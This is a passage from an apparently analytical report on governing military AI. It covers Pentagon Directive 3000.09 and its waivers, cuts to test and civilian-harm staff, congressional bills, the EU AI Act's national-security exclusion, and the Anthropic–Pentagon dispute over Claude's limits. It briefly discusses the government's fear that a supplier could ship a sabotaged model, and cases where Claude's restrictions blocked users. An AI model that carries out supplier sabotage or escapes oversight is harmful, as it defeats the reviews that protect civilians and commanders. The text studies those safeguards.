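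*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published in November, offers more systematic evidence, but about an earlier conflict. It examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found that harm to civilians increased when the military introduced the technology. It found no evidence that AI reduced this harm. A companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), presents these findings as a challenge to advocates who say AI made targeting more accurate.

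The finding weakens that claim, because the advocates should be able to point to some improvement. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the additional deaths, because the number of strikes, the rules for approving them and the enemy's behaviour can all change at the same time as the software. Maven has also changed a great deal since its first experiments, so the results may not apply to Iran.

### What secrecy prevents anyone from concluding

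No legal review of Maven appears to be public. There are at least three possible explanations. American lawyers may have reviewed the system and classified the result. They may have reviewed only the missiles and bombs, as the narrower US practice allows. Or they may have examined parts of Maven under some other procedure. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, and no public evidence shows that Maven escaped legal review or that it passed one.

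Hudson complains that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after an attack causes grave civilian harm. Military investigators may still look into such an attack, but the public may not learn whether the software contributed to it. In November, more than eight months after the campaign began, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and protecting civilians. Klare reports that the United States also stayed away from the United Nations talks on military AI in June.

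Even an accurate error rate would not settle the argument about Maven. Suppose officers working without it wrongly identify 2 per cent of their targets, and officers using it wrongly identify 1 per cent. If the first group attacks 1,300 targets, it makes 26 mistakes. If the second attacks ten times as many in the same period, it makes 130. The Pentagon and its critics could then both cite accurate figures, because the error rate would have halved while the number of strikes on wrong targets was five times as high.

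An investigator judging the real campaign would need to know how many targets Maven proposed, how many were wrong, and what officers would have attacked without it. The Pentagon has good reasons to keep some of this secret, since an enemy could exploit a list of the software's weaknesses. It would reveal much less by disclosing whether lawyers reviewed Maven before the campaign, and whether they examined its target proposals or only the weapons used in the strikes.

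## Whether the Pentagon's own checks have lasted

Article 36 does not bind the United States, whose civilian AI rules exclude weapons. The country relies mainly on checks inside the Pentagon, which makes it a good test of whether internal rules can substitute for law. Since January 2025, Pentagon leaders have wanted to give soldiers AI quickly and have regarded many of the department's rules as obstacles.

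### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, allows autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve each one before formal development and again before soldiers start using it in operations, unless an exemption applies.

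The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The table lists the main things they must verify.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and procedures allow it in practice |
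| Wrong targets | The design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Technical testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed reliability in those conditions, and engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

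These demands resemble the EU AI Act's rules on risk, oversight and monitoring more closely than Article 36 does. Like the Act, the directive sets no fixed threshold for passing. It calls for designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and states that this does not mean eliminating risk by never attacking anything.

A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Retraining software to recognise tanks disguised with tyres would involve at least two of those changes, but officials would still have to decide whether they were large enough to require new approvals.

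The exemptions are wide. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need the senior officials' approval, even if software finds and ranks the targets first. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects such as missiles and drones are also exempt, provided an operator can intervene. An AI system that shot down drones over a base would therefore normally be exempt, so the review is unlikely to cause delays in drone defence. Exempt weapons still need technical testing and a legal review.

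The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or systems that are not weapons. If the hypothetical company's vision model chose and attacked vehicles from a drone, it would need both approvals. If it only ranked vehicles on a screen at headquarters, as part of a platform like Maven, the directive probably would not cover it.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need", a term the directive does not define. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the Pentagon must still test the weapon and have lawyers review it.

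### Whether the directive has changed, and how often officials use it

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No replacement is publicly known to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read. The White House also planned a classified annex to the June order, so some of the new rules may stay secret.

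There is no public count of the weapons that have gone through the senior review, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials have ever refused one. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system". Three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about it. The Dutch government has at least disclosed that its weapons reviewers attach conditions to most approvals.

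Congress can now see a small part of the process. The text in AGORA requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive or a successor to it, describing the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it will last. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* identifies this as Section 1061 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. According to Lawfare, that act became law in December 2025.

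The notice requirement stops a deputy secretary from waiving the review without Congress finding out. But it does not show how many weapons the officials approve in the ordinary way, or how many qualify for an exemption. It also may not cover a waiver by the Barrier Removal Board, whose power comes from Hegseth's January memorandum rather than the directive. And if a rewritten directive dropped the senior review, there would be no waivers to report.

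Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a 12 June letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked whether 90 days was long enough to analyze the danger to American troops. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire, or to civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then restrict American use of their bases and airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people. Gallego was arguing that the reviews protect American military power as well as foreign civilians, and a government in an arms race should find that harder to dismiss than an argument about civilians alone.

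### The test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the officials buying a weapon would judge whether it worked in realistic combat conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes, evaluates the results and reports to Congress. Directive 3000.09 adds duties, including overseeing test standards for autonomous weapons and setting standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding.

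An independent check on test plans matters because a short test can easily miss a serious fault. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong object in 1 engagement out of 50. A service that runs 20 trials has about a two-thirds chance of seeing no such mistake. With 100 trials, that chance falls to about 13 per cent. A programme office that is behind schedule might prefer 20 trials, so someone outside that office has to be able to insist on 100.

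In late May 2025, Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink from 94 people to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. His memorandum said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that no statute required, and that this work made it harder to deliver weapons quickly. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Hegseth could not abolish the office, because it exists by statute. But the statute requires sufficient staff without giving a number, which left him free to halve the staff. The office's duties under Directive 3000.09 come from Pentagon policy, so on Hegseth's reasoning they would be among the first cut. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether the smaller office still performs all of them.

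The Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds in its 2027 budget request, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Supporters of the cuts can fairly say that the services would still have to test their weapons, and that a second layer of testers adds expense and delay. But the office was meant to remove the conflict of interest that arises when the services test weapons they want.

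The financial year began on 1 October, but Congress had not settled the office's budget by 15 November. The defence spending bill of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still a draft that members had yet to amend and approve.

### Military lawyers and civilian harm staff

Uniformed lawyers conduct weapons reviews and advise commanders on attacks. In February 2025 Hegseth announced that he was replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He told reporters that he did not want them to be "roadblocks" to the president's orders. In September 2025 the Pentagon approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges, to help clear a backlog of cases.

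Neither decision changed the rules on weapons review, and the Pentagon does not publish how many lawyers do these reviews. The loan may not have taken any lawyers off that work. The dismissals are more worrying, because a reviewer's main power is to tell a superior that a weapon would be unlawful. A lawyer who has seen the service's top lawyer dismissed may be slower to say so, though this effect is hard to measure from outside.

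The Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm has lost resources too. It helps commanders anticipate civilian deaths before an attack and investigate them afterwards. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the Trump administration "significantly curtailed" resources for assessing civilian harm and reviewing operations. The closest thing to an official reason is Hegseth's slogan of September 2025, "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", which does not mention the programme.

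The rule behind the programme has apparently outlasted much of the programme's funding. The Pentagon issued its instruction on civilian harm in December 2023, and the Department of Defense's *DTM-26-001* (2026), a memorandum of 9 June, still lists the instruction as a reference. Someone who compared only the Pentagon's published rules from 2024 and 2026 could conclude that little had changed.

Even when a check catches a problem, commanders can ignore the warning. The latest reporting cited by Just Security indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation, and nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error.

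### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee responded to the administration's changes in June 2026, in its draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027. According to Liang, the draft would put the directive's existing review process into law and add criteria for technical testing. It would also make the test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The committee proposed this larger role in the same year that the Pentagon proposed to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

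The draft tries to explain "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive has used without clearly defining it. A system would have to let operators supervise it, stop it and take manual control, and give them enough data to monitor it. It would also have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets, which Article 36 does not require.

The committee would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because they are more common than disasters. If an operator noticed that the vision model had labelled a school bus as a troop carrier, nobody would be hurt and there might be no formal investigation. With a record of ten such cases, engineers could see that the model has trouble with buses.

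The draft prohibits using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would still allow software to recommend targets for nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning that too, but the committee left her proposal out.

The text largely supports the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urges it to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. The wording mostly follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on 8 June, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft within days. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the committee sent the whole bill to the Senate by 18 votes to 9. Senator Mark Kelly, who had contributed some of the AI provisions, voted against the bill because of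 its $1.15 trillion cost and the Pentagon's lack of transparency.

Under the provision, the Pentagon could still revise the directive, but the new version would have to keep whatever the statute required. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore slightly overstate its effect when they write that it would effectively override Trump's order to rewrite the directive.

### The rival bills and the House version

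Other senators wanted more precise tests, but Just Security's comparison of their bills finds that most require testing without defining a successful result. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill is an exception, as it would require evidence that AI systems used for force make no more errors than trained human operators. Maven would have failed in early testing, when it correctly identified 60 per cent of tanks, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Slotkin's standard gives reviewers a pass mark, which the directive lacks, but it does not account for software that also increases the number of strikes.

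Senator Adam Schiff's bill has the most detailed testing rules. It would require trials with a realistic civilian presence and an assessment of how people and machines work together. Neither the EU AI Act nor Article 36 requires such trials of human oversight. Gillibrand's bill would require a person to give extra review to uncertain or unusual outputs. A bill by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, which the committee added to its draft, would require the Pentagon to study whether soldiers lose essential skills when they rely on AI.

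The House Armed Services Committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, telling it to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this version would extend the directive to AI that supports or influences decisions about force, including target development, operational planning and the choice of munitions. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He pointed out that people with different expertise check one another on a traditional planning staff, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan.

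The House committee's proposal would close the directive's largest gap, since software like Maven can influence thousands of strikes without being a weapon. The Senate committee's text would be harder for a future defence secretary to undo. A final act could combine the two proposals.

The act was not yet law in the autumn. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* on 15 October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's was still the committee's text. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to include such rules, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The act was probably still unfinished at the end of November, because Pentagon officials were then planning to ask Congress for legal powers that it would usually grant in the act.

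### Whether internal rules are fragile or adaptable

Those powers are for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for the military's drones. The Senate committee also recommended such a command, so the two sides agree on the goal. But Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a 30 November memorandum allows for going ahead without new legislation, in which case the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

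People who think internal rules are fragile can point to this memorandum and to much else since 2025. Internal checks do not limit the military much if it can remove them when they become inconvenient. One deputy secretary approved the 2023 directive, and a later one could cancel it. Hegseth halved the test office and replaced the top military lawyers without a vote in Congress. Trump's June order ended the Biden administration's framework for national security AI in one sentence.

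On the opposite reading, these rules are useful because officials can change them. AI has changed a great deal since 2012, and a statute from that year would now be badly out of date. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that Trump's order puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. CSIS wants the next version to treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would make the rules stricter. Officials can also correct internal guidance quickly. Hegseth signed his instructions on drone defence on 28 September and had issued a "corrected copy" by 10 November, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

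Statutes, by contrast, can last too long. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports legislation on AI targeting but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as the technology improves. If Congress wrote an accuracy test into law, the Pentagon might have to keep using it years after engineers had found a better one.

The directive's history supports the second reading. It stayed in force through Trump's first term, Biden's officials revised it but kept the senior review, and Trump's second administration ordered an update rather than a repeal. The directive has now lasted 14 years, with revisions. It is harder to tell whether the review has lasted in practice, because the Pentagon does not disclose how often it happens.

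The record on staff and money supports the first reading. The rules on rigorous testing and civilian harm depend on people to run the tests and investigate the harm, so Hegseth did not have to rewrite either rule to weaken it. A statute alone would not have prevented this, since the test office had been established by law for more than 40 years when he cut it in half. Congress would also have to specify a minimum staff or pay for one.

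Congress has begun to correct the Pentagon, but slowly. Hegseth cut the test office less than five months after Trump's inauguration, whereas the only new legal limit on the directive so far is the duty to report waivers. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's policy power. The Senate version would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, which suggests that legislators don't trust the department to follow instructions.

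Civilian law can change too. The EU postponed its duties for border systems less than a week before they were due to start. But the EU's legislators had to vote on the change and publish it, so anyone could see which protections they had delayed and until when. If the Pentagon's three senior officials stopped reviewing autonomous weapons, the public might not find out for years.

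## Whether the exclusion stays within military use

The border force's watchtowers and the army's drones have so far been separate products, but the hypothetical company could sell one vision model to both customers, and either could later find another use for it. The EU AI Act has rules for these cases, but they only work if someone notices that the purpose has changed.

### When a system changes purpose

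If an army lent its drones to a police force for a week, the drones would fall under the Act, because Recital 24 covers even temporary use for another purpose. Besliu's Tech Policy Press article, *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (2026), quotes a similar reading by Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify.

The police's duties then depend on the new use. If they only count people at a demonstration, the heavier rules probably don't apply, for the same reason they don't apply to the hospital's car park. If they add live face recognition in public places, one of the Act's bans applies, with narrow exceptions. If border guards borrow the drones to find people crossing a river, the system is high-risk. Once the postponed duties start in December 2027, the border force would have to make sure someone had completed a conformity assessment before the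 first flight. It is unclear whether the company would have to hand over its documents for this, because it sold the drone software outside the Act.

In the opposite case, the army buys the watchtower software and installs it in its drones. The company still has its duties for the towers but does not have to assess the drones. If the drones are armed or help to choose targets, a state bound by Article 36 must review them, starting when it considers the purchase. If the army uses the software only to watch the fence around a barracks, probably neither law requires anyone to check it.

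The company might also advertise one product for both border control and war. It would then have to make the product comply with the Act before selling it, though the army could still use it outside the Act. The company would have assessed the software for flagging people at a border, but the Act would not have required anyone to test how well it picks targets.

Vogiatzoglou concludes in Verfassungsblog that companies supplying both military and civilian customers will have to develop at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. That seems too strong, because an army can buy the compliant version. A separate military version would not save the company the cost of compliance, since it would still have to assess the version it sells to the border force. Vogiatzoglou herself doubts that building systems solely for national security would be profitable. But a company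 with only military customers has no commercial reason to comply.

### The European court rulings of 2020

On 6 October 2020, the Court of Justice of the EU decided two cases on national security and communications data. Privacy International, a British campaign group, had challenged rules under which telecoms companies gave intelligence agencies bulk data about who contacted whom, when and from where. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, had challenged rules that made companies store such data. Several governments argued that EU law did not apply because national security was their own responsibility under the EU treaty.

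The court disagreed, ruling that EU law applies when a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers, even if the purpose is national security. In the British case, it ruled that EU law did not allow the bulk transfers. In the French case, it accepted that a government could order companies to store everyone's data, but only for a limited time, in response to a serious threat that was genuine and present or foreseeable, and subject to independent review.

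These rulings left governments free to act by themselves. Vogiatzoglou reads them as limiting the national security exception to purely governmental activity. The AI Act's exclusion makes no such distinction, since it applies "regardless of the type of entity". She argues that the exclusion may therefore conflict with higher-ranking case law, and that a future ruling could narrow it.

The difference would matter if an intelligence service wanted to use the vision model in a city. The service could run the model on its own cameras, which would be a purely governmental activity, or the government could order the company to run the model on images from shops and send the alerts to the service. EU law would cover the second arrangement under the 2020 reasoning, but the AI Act's wording would exclude both.

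The argument's weak point is that the judges in 2020 were interpreting a privacy law that already imposed duties on telecoms companies. They decided that governments could not escape that law by invoking national security, not that every EU law must cover national security. The AI Act's legislators explicitly excluded private companies, so the court would have to override clear words. It could more easily interpret "exclusively" strictly, since it has long read security exceptions narrowly.

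Under the rulings, data protection law already limits some excluded systems. Vogiatzoglou points out that EU data protection law may still apply to a system that uses personal data first collected by a private company. The company with the shop images might therefore have to justify collecting and sharing them. That would protect the shoppers' privacy but would not necessarily reveal that the model misses children.

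### Where national security ends and public security begins

The AI Act covers policing and other public security work but not national security. In the French case, the court described national security as protecting "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society", including from terrorism. EU law describes public security in similar terms, but the court distinguished the two by the nature and seriousness of the threat. Vogiatzoglou interprets this to mean that a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while the risks to public security are general and permanent.

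She objects that nobody can apply this test when building and selling a system. A government might learn that an armed group plans to cross the border, and put the watchtowers under its intelligence service to look for the group. That use is plausibly national security. Six months later the group has not appeared, but the towers are still running, and most of their alerts concern families seeking asylum. The software is the same as on the first day, and the company may not know that its use has changed.

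If border guards also act on those alerts for ordinary border control, the use is no longer exclusively for national security and the Act should apply. But an official would have to admit this or a regulator find out. Police and intelligence services increasingly work together, which makes it harder to say whose purpose a system serves. Until a case reaches the court, the European Commission and national authorities have to enforce the boundary, and Vogiatzoglou expects that some governments may try to stretch national security to cover border management.

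### From armed forces into civilian life

Even when everyone agrees that a military system has entered civilian use, the assessment may come late. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that by then regulators cannot fully examine how the developers collected the data and trained the model, or what they assumed. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warned that systems developed under military conditions may fail to meet EU standards when repurposed. Their training data may be classified, biased towards particular operations, or collected without consent.

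Suppose an army trains a drone model on classified images of a front line. Most of the people in those images may be adult men, many of them soldiers. A border force that takes over the model can test it on new pictures of children and discover that it fails to detect many of the children. It is much harder to find a fault that nobody thinks to test for, such as a tendency to confuse a pushchair with a weapon. The border force might have thought of that test if it had seen the training images, but the army will not release them.

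The critics are right that assessors see less when the assessment comes late. But the assessment can still stop the system, because a provider that cannot document its training data has not met the Act's requirements. The company could then pay to retrain the model on images it is allowed to show. The greater danger is self-assessment, because a border force that already has the drones and wants to keep them has a reason to accept incomplete records.

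Gambula disputes that military AI develops without governance. He says defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". He has a point, since an army can refuse to buy a system that fails its specification. But those standards serve the army's needs, and an army may have no reason to specify how well a drone detects children at a river. Gambula also says national authorities "can choose to adopt" shared European frameworks for defence standards. Slijper doubts that one set of checks would be enough for systems that keep changing.

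The EU itself pays for some of this technology. Besliu describes two projects financed by the European Defence Fund:

- FaRADAI, which received €18 million, involves several companies, including the German firm Hensoldt, and concerns AI that can adapt to military settings where data is scarce.
- EU-GUARDIAN, which received €13.5 million, is a project led by the Spanish firm Indra to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks.

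Both firms also develop technology with civilian uses. Indra is marketing its IndraMind system for defence and for modernising civil infrastructure. Hensoldt makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft, but it told Besliu that nobody has deployed either for civilian purposes. Neither firm explained what stops data and tools from passing between its military and civilian work. A Commission spokesperson said the fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that". Besliu found no single EU institution with the authority to track the systems after a project ends.

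This shows that regulators would have trouble finding out whether either project had put an unassessed system into civilian use, though not that either has done so. The transfer may also be desirable, since a hospital could benefit from good software for handling cyber attacks. The hospital's use would probably not count as high-risk merely because the software came from an army, so in that case the Act might require little even if everyone followed it.

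### From civilian companies into armed forces

Civilian technology also moves into military use. Claude, a general-purpose language model made by the American company Anthropic, has civilian users all over the world. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

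Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. The Pentagon's terms allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

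Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on weapons mainly on technical grounds. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this use, given how grave a mistake could be, and that the company had based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". If he is right, a promise to use Claude lawfully would not prevent the harm. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

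The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having any say. Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. This position has a good democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not the head of a software company. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their software will do what they ask.

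Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, also complained that Anthropic had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He said this would be little use during a missile attack. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified this as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

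Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the new clause. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

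The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two statutes

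Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its criticism of the government. She also found that the company had no proper chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

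During that case, the government changed its account of the danger. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers then argued that the company might supply a corrupted new version. They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the main difference was the government's distrust of the company.

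The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) reached the opposite result on 25 September under a broader law from 2018. By two votes to one, it upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges also noted times when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked.

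Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law's references to sabotage and malicious functions showed that "manipulate" meant acting deceptively, not openly enforcing a contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Both rulings can stand, because the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Lin's ruling bars the agencies it covers from carrying out Trump's ban and sets aside Hegseth's wider boycott of the company. The appeals court's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain. Contractors may go further. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advise them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

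Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The exclusion remains in force in the meantime.

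### Whether a supplier's terms amount to a safety review

Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets. Anthropic had reached its own view from training and testing, and put it into a contract, so the limit on autonomous weapons resembles a technical test result. The limit on surveillance is closer to a policy judgment, because Anthropic objected to some uses even if Claude performed them well and the law allowed them.

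But a contract term can't do most of what a review does. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce its limits technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. Similarly, if the hypothetical company forbade the army to let its vision model attack anyone without a person's approval, the army could break the rule for months before the company found out, perhaps through news reports.

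A supplier's terms also cover only what it chooses to restrict. Anthropic's two limits, as the court describes them, would apparently let officers use Claude to suggest targets as long as people made the decisions. Human Rights Watch worries about this kind of decision support. A supplier can drop its terms to win a contract, and Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its own. The Pentagon can also turn to a supplier with fewer limits.

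The Pentagon's own tests are closer to a safety review. Each time the Pentagon wants to install a new Claude model, it and outside cloud companies check the model's security and evaluate how it responds to realistic requests. They compare the results with baseline models and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, so they are independent of the company that makes the model, but not of the Pentagon, which uses it. Testing would be the obvious way to look for the corrupted version that the government feared, and Lin found no explanation in the Pentagon's record of why it would miss one.

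The government may be right that no test could reliably find deliberate sabotage, but that would be a reason for caution about every supplier's models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas said it was "still unpredictable". Both descriptions also fit Claude's competitors. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and pointed to the "very real prospect of new red lines". A buyer may reasonably prefer a supplier it trusts, but a more cooperative supplier's model could still misidentify a school as a barracks.

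Supplier terms are more useful as a warning to weapons reviewers. A reviewer who learns that a maker considers its model unfit for autonomous attacks should ask for the test results behind that opinion. A clause permitting any lawful use does not prevent the reviewer from asking. But if suppliers learn that they may lose government business by raising such concerns, fewer will volunteer that information.

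### How civilian rules reach armed forces anyway

Civilian law may affect armed forces even where it excludes them. Cheverton (2025) argues that the boundaries of such exclusions are "at best" porous when a technology has both civilian and military uses. The report, *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, was written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI. It is aimed at defence officials and their suppliers, and mostly treats these effects as risks to manage.

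Cheverton expects civilian rules to affect defence in three ways. They can shape the market and so determine which products an army can buy. Courts can interpret civilian laws in ways that limit what armed forces may do, especially outside military operations, where questions of contractual or criminal liability arise. Rules can also make military systems costlier or riskier to develop. For example, if a law restricted the use of AI in policing, a company might sell fewer surveillance systems and charge the army more for each one. Privacy and copyright law could also limit the data available to train any model, including a military one.

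The effect could be helpful for the vision model. If the EU's data rules lead the company to add thousands of pictures of children for the border force, it will probably use the improved model in the version it sells to the army. The drones would then count the people near a target more accurately, even though no law required the improvement. Cheverton wants defence technical standards to match civilian ones as far as possible, and recommends adopting civilian tools for assessing risk and safety, partly to save money.

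This indirect protection is unreliable because it depends on the company having civilian customers and using the same model for them and the army. An army that buys from a specialist arms maker might get no such protection. The improved data would also leave the army's plans unreviewed, including any plan to attack people in their homes.

Military customers can also influence the civilian market. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes Anthropic's warning that the appeals court's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and armies might respond by keeping separate terms for each, as Anthropic did. It might also decide that publishing what its model cannot safely do is bad for business, and then its civilian customers would know less about the model too.

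## Why states check some sectors more closely than others

The EU will soon require companies to assess software for screening job applicants before they sell it, but will not require this for targeting software sold to armies. Danger cannot explain the difference, since airliners and medical devices can also kill people and face some of the strictest checks. Six other explanations are plausible, and because they lead to different predictions, comparing sectors and countries can help show which are right.

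### Six uses compared

The table scores six uses of technology on the five questions from the first section. A 2 means a strong check, a 1 a partial one, and a 0 little or none. The medical row is based on American rules, and the rows for hiring, policing and intelligence are based on EU rules, as if the AI Act's postponed duties already applied.

| Use | Compulsory before use | Independent reviewer | Clear standard | Visible to outsiders | Consequences of failure | Total |
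|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
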